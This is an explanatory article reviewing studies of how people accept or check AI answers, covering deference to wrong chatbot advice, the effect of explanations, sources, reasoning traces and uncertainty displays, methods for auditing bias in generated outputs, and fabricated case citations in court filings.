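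Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every adopted error as surrender, but they observed only the final answer, so they can't distinguish someone who copied the chatbot from someone who considered its justification and found it convincing.

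Many people might also have made the same mistakes without the chatbot. In the first experiment, 54% of the answers people gave without AI were wrong, and the chatbot always offered the most tempting wrong answer. If the people who consulted it were as able as everyone else, its advice would account for only about a third of the errors they adopted.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, solved more of the problems where the chatbot was wrong.

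### The disappearing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but in real life people can also decline to, which psychologists call judgment suspension. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still suspend judgment when they have AI advice, in five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants.

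All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that web text rarely mentions, so that when the assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, was asked about them, its answers would usually be made up. In Study 1a, participants could query the model live. In the later studies, they received one of three answers the researchers had saved for each question. Participants saw the advice automatically in Study 4 but had to ask for it in the other studies.

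In the studies with stakes, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
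| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. It also reduced the number of correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In Study 2, when nothing was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

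When a wrong answer carries no penalty, writing down the assistant's suggestion is sensible even for someone who doubts it. Low effort may also explain part of the drop in declined answers. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as judgment suspension, and participants who didn't want to think could now copy the assistant's answer instead.

The results with stakes are therefore more informative. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, people with AI and stakes reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate answering was worthwhile, but only 17% of their answers were correct. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without AI about 7 cents. People without AI also answered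 too often, since their average confidence was 38 but they declined only 21% of the time.

Stakes did make people more careful in other ways. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, down from 5.4, and on 4.5 in Study 3, down from 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would cause a smaller increase in declining to answer among people with AI than among people without it, but they found no such difference in any of the three studies.

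The saved advice was slightly more accurate than the team intended. Two of the 18 answers, a white uniform and a green turtle, are correct according to the published key, so a participant who copied every suggestion would get about 11% right on average. Without stakes, participants with AI got between 7% and 11% right, close to what they would get by copying nearly every suggestion.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. They didn't test this explanation, which would connect their results to the older experiments on ease. Everyone who had AI received fluent advice, so trust in AI or the convenience of having an answer could explain the results equally well. A direct test would be to give people the same wrong answer in clear prose and in clumsy prose.

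### When accepting the answer makes sense

These experiments are a poor guide to how often people make mistakes with AI in everyday use, because the researchers set the error rate. Shaw and Nave designed their chatbot to be wrong half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that were much easier for stronger models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most of them correctly when the team tested them, although all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong.

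If an assistant is usually right, accepting its answers unchecked can be the best policy. Suppose it gives 950 right answers in 1,000, and a reader who knows little about the subject tries to catch the errors. The reader rejects half of the 50 wrong answers, but also 5% of the right ones, and replaces them with their own answers, which are right 30% of the time. The reader ends up with about 924 right answers, 26 fewer than if they had accepted everything.

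In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants answered difficult exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model. The models were mediocre on these questions, but participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

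In Shaw and Nave's study, correct advice from the chatbot raised accuracy more than wrong advice lowered it. If people used the chatbot as they did in the study, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

The argument for deferring to an assistant is weaker when a reader can check the answer rather than guess. Looking up a drug dose takes a minute, and a wrong dose can kill someone. A reader who defers also needs to know how reliable the assistant is on the question at hand, and its average accuracy can mislead. Suppose it is right on 99% of 930 common questions and 40% of 70 obscure ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but a reader who applies that figure to an obscure question overestimates its reliability by 55 percentage points. Language models make more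 errors about rare facts, which are also the ones a reader is least likely to know.

Deferring may be reasonable, but Shaw and Nave's participants caught few errors. They rejected 20% of wrong advice and 7% of right advice, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. In the third experiment, their average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

That four-in-five figure may not hold for a better assistant. People may check less when errors are rare and so miss a larger share of them, or they may recognise a rare error more easily because it stands out. Marcoccia and colleagues say no one has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

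People usually defer less than this to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's. But participants started without a firm answer to most of the film questions, so it is less surprising that they accepted a suggestion.

### Longer answers and expressions of doubt

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In two main experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

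The researchers scored participants by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often a participant was more confident in the right one. Random guessing would score 0.50. Participants averaged between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models.

The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter. Users don't see that number and have to rely on the wording of the answer. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

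The team then varied the explanations, beginning some with "I am sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These phrases strongly affected people's confidence, so readers respond to expressed doubt.

The length of an explanation also affected people's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the third version. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

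The researchers chose questions to cover the models' full range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. This selection makes people look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary questions. It has less effect on the comparison of long and short explanations, because the same questions appeared with both.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether readers notice mistakes in an explanation and reject the answer. They had 308 people each answer eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

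| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' protection against wrong answers.

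In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier test had answered correctly. On most of these questions, the wrong answer seemed more plausible from the start.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, from Theta, put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

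The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. Still, it makes sense that contradictions help readers catch errors, because a reader can spot one without knowing anything about South America. Even so, most people accepted the wrong answer when the contradiction was visible. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers also have fewer such clues to the remaining errors.

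Most participants (189 of 308) also never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. All of the sources were real and relevant to the question, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides.

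Links to sources can reassure people even when an answer is wrong. When answers had no explanations, participants' average confidence after a wrong answer was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Some said that sources made the answers seem more credible.

### Reasoning traces

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and some products show users the trace or a summary of it. A trace resembles a person's working, but it may leave out what influenced the answer, as the hiring tests showed. It can still help if readers can follow and check the steps.

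Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested traces on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve such problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The team assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

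| Shown to participants | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted wrong answers just as often. These results support only half of the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. On this evidence, traces helped slightly overall.

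Readers accepted wrong answers about four points more often when they saw an explanation in favour of the answer, and about seven points less often when they saw arguments for and against it. Each condition had roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Participants found the trace helpful for 56.5% of the answers that came with one. They judged 86.7% of those answers to be correct, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted just 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. Participants therefore trusted answers much more when they found the trace helpful, but did not judge them more accurately. But they rated the traces after seeing the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

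### Readers who know the subject

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the questions, because the researchers chose questions that people would find hard. Someone who knows the subject can notice errors without relying on how an answer reads.

Palod and colleagues have some evidence for this. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Among those who saw only the model's answer, people who said they knew the answer judged the model's correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for those who thought they might solve it and 46.7% for those who said they couldn't. Few participants said they knew the answer, so the first figure is imprecise. The participants were also high school graduates judging their own knowledge, not professional scientists.

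People who thought they might be able to solve the problem did worse with a summary of the reasoning than with any other kind of explanation. They were right 51.8% of the time with the summary, compared with 64.0% when they saw arguments for and against. The groups were too small to support a firm conclusion, but partial knowledge might let a reader follow a short argument without being able to find its mistake.

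General experience in a field may not be enough either. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students all knew how to program, yet they approved more wrong programs after the model's preference training. But a professional reviewing code for their own product would often have more time and know what the program was supposed to do.

Relying on AI could also weaken the knowledge that lets experts catch its errors. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of colonoscopies at several medical centres, which reported that doctors became worse at unaided diagnosis after working with AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the decline.

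## How bias and error can be detected

A reader can check a single statement against a reliable source, but a tester has to count many outputs to detect a skew in generated pictures. One picture of a male surgeon could come from a generator that draws 60% of surgeons as men or from one that draws them all as men.

### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a person" ten times, each time in a new conversation, and gets ten White faces. If 60% of the people the generator draws were White, this would happen about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Ten pictures are therefore enough to expose a large default. They don't prove that the generator draws only White people, since one that draws them 74% of the time would produce ten in a row about 5% of the time. The user also has to decide what to count before looking, because anyone who searches ten pictures for some pattern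 in age, hair or clothing will probably find one.

Smaller gaps need many more outputs. Testers often aim for 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the test would detect a real gap of the expected size four times out of five, and would raise a false alarm one time in 20 if there were no gap. For a paired audit, the approximate formula is

pairs needed = 7.85 × share of pairs that disagree ÷ gap²

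The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power.

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates in a pair different answers 5.8% of the time, with a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0212², so detecting that gap would take about 1,000 pairs. The answers would differ in about 58 of them. If names had no effect, about 29 of those would favour each group, but at the measured rates about 40 would favour the White-coded name and 18 the Black-coded one.

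The table applies the same standard to other models in that audit and to Stable Diffusion's pictures of doctors, using the equivalent formula for a single share. The reference for the pictures is the share of US physicians who are women, 39.2%.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits of doctors, 8.8% women | 30.4 | about 16 pictures |
| Doctors at work, 53.4% women | 14.2 | about 95 pictures |
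| Doctors' faces, 38.2% women | 1.0 | about 19,000 pictures |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race gap in hiring | 2.12 | about 1,000 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, race gap in hiring | 0.70 | about 6,600 pairs |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race gap in hiring | 0.14 | about 300,000 pairs |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. The 24,024 pairs in the hiring audit were far too few to detect a gap as small as GPT-5.4-mini's, so the model's result doesn't rule out a small average effect of names. It does limit the size of that effect, with a rough 95% interval from 0.5 points in favour of Black-coded names to 0.2 points in favour of White-coded ones.

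These numbers hold only if the outputs are independent. Sending one pair to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero would produce nearly the same two answers every time and reveal almost nothing about other applicants. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting. Because pairs for the same job might get similar answers, they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole postings. This changed none of their main conclusions.

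Running many tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a tester who checks 20 unbiased occupations at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding a skew in at least one. An employer with only a few dozen real applicants can't detect a two-point gap from its own decisions, but it can create and test as many paired profiles as it needs.

### One portrait from many pictures

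Most people will never run such a count or read a table of results. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) condensed thousands of generated images into 40 composite portraits that show what a generator typically draws. The method needs only the images, so outsiders can also use it on commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

Researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for portraits using short prompts such as "a doctor" or "a felon". A program located the eyes and nose in each picture and discarded faces that were turned or tilted too far. It then rotated, scaled and moved the rest so that the eyes were in the same place. Finally, it took the median colour at each point in the frame across the pictures for each prompt.

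A classifier labelled only six of the 40 composites as women, including the nurse, the receptionist and the orphan. Portraits of criminal and marginalised groups, such as prisoners and refugees, had darker skin than those of white-collar workers.

To test whether the composite portraits inform people, Ding and colleagues showed 291 American adults either the portraits or a table with the same kind of information. Both groups recognised the gender and skin-tone biases and understood the results about equally well. Both also trusted AI outputs less afterwards. The portrait group spent an average of 56 seconds looking, 32% less than the table group's 83 seconds. Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the patterns than those who saw the table (3.90 against 3.02), although this comparison uses only part of the sample.

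A composite shows the typical image but not how much the images vary. If 60% of a generator's doctors have light skin, the median at most points on the face will come from a light-skinned doctor, so the portrait will look much as it would at 95%. A composite also doesn't compare the generator's output with real-world figures. Any occupation with a clear male majority would probably produce a man's face, even if the generator matched the workforce exactly. Composites are therefore good for showing people that a default exists, but measuring its size requires counting the images in each group.

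### When people check an answer

Readers can check a factual statement without a sample of outputs, but many don't. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could check them on any other website, and a browser extension logged the addresses they visited.

Eighty-two people consulted a source other than AI on every question, while 63 never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The clearest predictor of whether people checked was their trust in chatbots in general, and those with more trust were less likely to check. People also searched the web more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject right ones.

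Visiting more websites did not predict higher accuracy. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because Yazan and colleagues picked facts on which sources conflict and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A 2001 study showed this in bottlenose dolphins, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous and many web pages credit the elephants, so a quick search could confirm the chatbot's mistake. Searching should work better for facts that reliable sources agree on.

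People also rarely followed the chatbot's own links, which led to 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. These figures may overstate how much people check in ordinary use. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

Half of the participants saw a friendly version of the chatbot, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of participants who saw the neutral version, though this result was only modestly significant. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on whether participants checked its answers.

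### Three checks and how they fail

Professional habits only partly help people detect errors. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, most of them PhD students, think aloud while using AI tools for tasks they had already planned. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise. Participants often checked when an output conflicted with something they already knew, so people new to a topic had fewer such cues.

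The simplest check is to try to open the cited source, which catches references that do not exist. One participant was reassured by the references' standard academic format before looking at any of them. Another received invented references, asked three times for better ones, and kept getting the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Some links led to missing or wrong pages.

A source may be real and still not support the claim. Several participants found papers whose titles matched their question but whose contents did not. Searching a paper for the AI's wording can also miss the relevant passage, because models rephrase. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and located the passage only after dropping the word "theory". *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out that copyright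 and paywalls can leave a model with only the abstract or a blog post about the work. A reader who checks the claim against the abstract alone could then miss the same details the model missed.

One successful check can also make people overconfident. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations in the past checked one of four new quotations, found it in the source and left the other three unchecked. If a tenth of such quotations were wrong, a single check would still find no error nine times out of ten.

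The third check is to ask again, preferably in a new conversation or with a different model. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions, and they will give the same wrong answer even less often. If both rely on the same misleading web page, they could agree on a false answer nearly 10% of the time. Asking again in the same conversation produces an even less independent answer, because the model's first answer is part of the input for its second.

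Yazan and colleagues recommend using other AI tools for verification because people who consulted them more were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted these tools more than they usually did. The heavier users' higher accuracy may therefore come from other differences between people, such as skill at judging sources, and the study gives little reason to think that consulting a second AI tool improves accuracy.

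Relying on AI to check information may also weaken a person's own ability to check it. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study in which 67 people judged pairs of news headlines and images over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined.

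The article describes no comparison group that practised without AI, so harder items or fatigue could have contributed to the decline. The researchers also found that people whose chatbots asked guiding questions were later better at unaided detection than those whose chatbots gave direct answers, although the questions slowed people down at first.

### Aids that change what readers accept

An aid that makes people distrust everything will reduce the number of wrong answers they accept, but it will also make them reject more right ones, so a fair test has to measure both effects. The table compares each aid with a control condition without it. The results for source links come from the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, and the next two rows come from the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used.

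| Aid | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | 78.2% → 68.2% | 32.8% → 26.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 54.2% → 46.9% | 39.6% → 32.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.2% → 54.0% | 39.6% → 25.0% |
| Abstention, self-rated experts | not tested | 61.8% → 46.7% |
| Abstention, everyone else | not tested | 26.6% → 31.9% |

The questions and participants differed between experiments, so the sizes of improvements in different rows can't be compared directly. Both measures improved with links to sources and with arguments on both sides, but the evidence that the arguments helped is weak. Detecting a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% with 80% power would take about 730 judgments of wrong answers per condition, even if every judgment were independent, and the experiment had only about 100.

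Stated uncertainty has had less consistent effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model had given a low probability.

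Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Scores for each reasoning step also reduced outside checking, as if people were using the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading is a poor guide to where the errors are, because a word may be shaded only because it has many synonyms, and an unshaded sentence can still be false.

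*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three other aids on 400 people: a permanent warning not to rely on the model, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve people's ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Some people became more confident after making a poor choice. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), the highlighting and the indirect answers also often slowed people down.

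When a system withholds answers it might get wrong, it removes some errors before anyone can accept them. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and readers accept 80% of the wrong ones, or eight. If the system withholds 20 answers, including eight of the 10 wrong ones, readers accept about two errors but lose 12 right answers. If it withholds 20 at random, they accept about six errors and lose about 18 right answers.

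*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how abstention affects trust in the advice an AI does give. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions among the first six. Both groups then received advice on the last two.

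People who rated their financial skill highly accepted 53.3% of that later advice, compared with 38.2% when the AI had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who feel competent, because they must keep weighing it against their own judgement.

All of the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention makes people better at rejecting wrong answers. Rejecting the advice wasn't always a mistake, because every decision had two equally good options, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other.

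### Invented cases in court filings

Courts are a severe test of these checks, because legal citations are meant to be looked up, and the filing lawyer, the opposing side and the judge all have a reason to do so. In June 2023, a New York federal court dealt with a filing in Mata v. Avianca that relied on cases invented by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated authorities for that case.

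The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026. By its October 10 update, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The count tripled in less than ten months, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Some of the increase may also come from courts getting better at noticing the problem.

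Sometimes several people miss the same fabricated citation. In Payne v. State, a prosecutor and a trial judge both missed two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four nonexistent cases and one nonexistent scholarly work. In a case still before India's Supreme Court, a lawyer alleges that a tribunal cited judgments that nobody can find.

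Several readers catch more errors than one only if each of them checks the work. If three readers each independently miss 30% of invented citations, 2.7% will get past all three, but that rises to 30% if the second and third don't check because they assume the first has. The court records don't establish that people relied on each other this way in Georgia or Quebec, but it would explain how errors that take a minute to find could go unnoticed for so long.

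Courts probably catch the errors that are easiest to detect. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in early May, 42 involved some fabricated material, usually a case that did not exist. Only six involved nothing but false quotations or misrepresented cases. A search of a legal database can expose an invented case, but someone has to read the judgment and compare it with the argument to find a misrepresented one. Misrepresented cases may therefore be more common in filings than in Charlotin's list.

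Lawyers accounted for 18 of the 50 decisions and people representing themselves for 28. Specialist software did not always prevent the problem, since the database attributes some of the lawyers' fabricated material to research products from LexisNexis and to CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better.

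UNC Law Library also quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Software can now do much of the work of checking that authorities exist, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Checking that they are accurately cited takes more work, because a citation can have the right name, court and date and still misstate what the judge decided.
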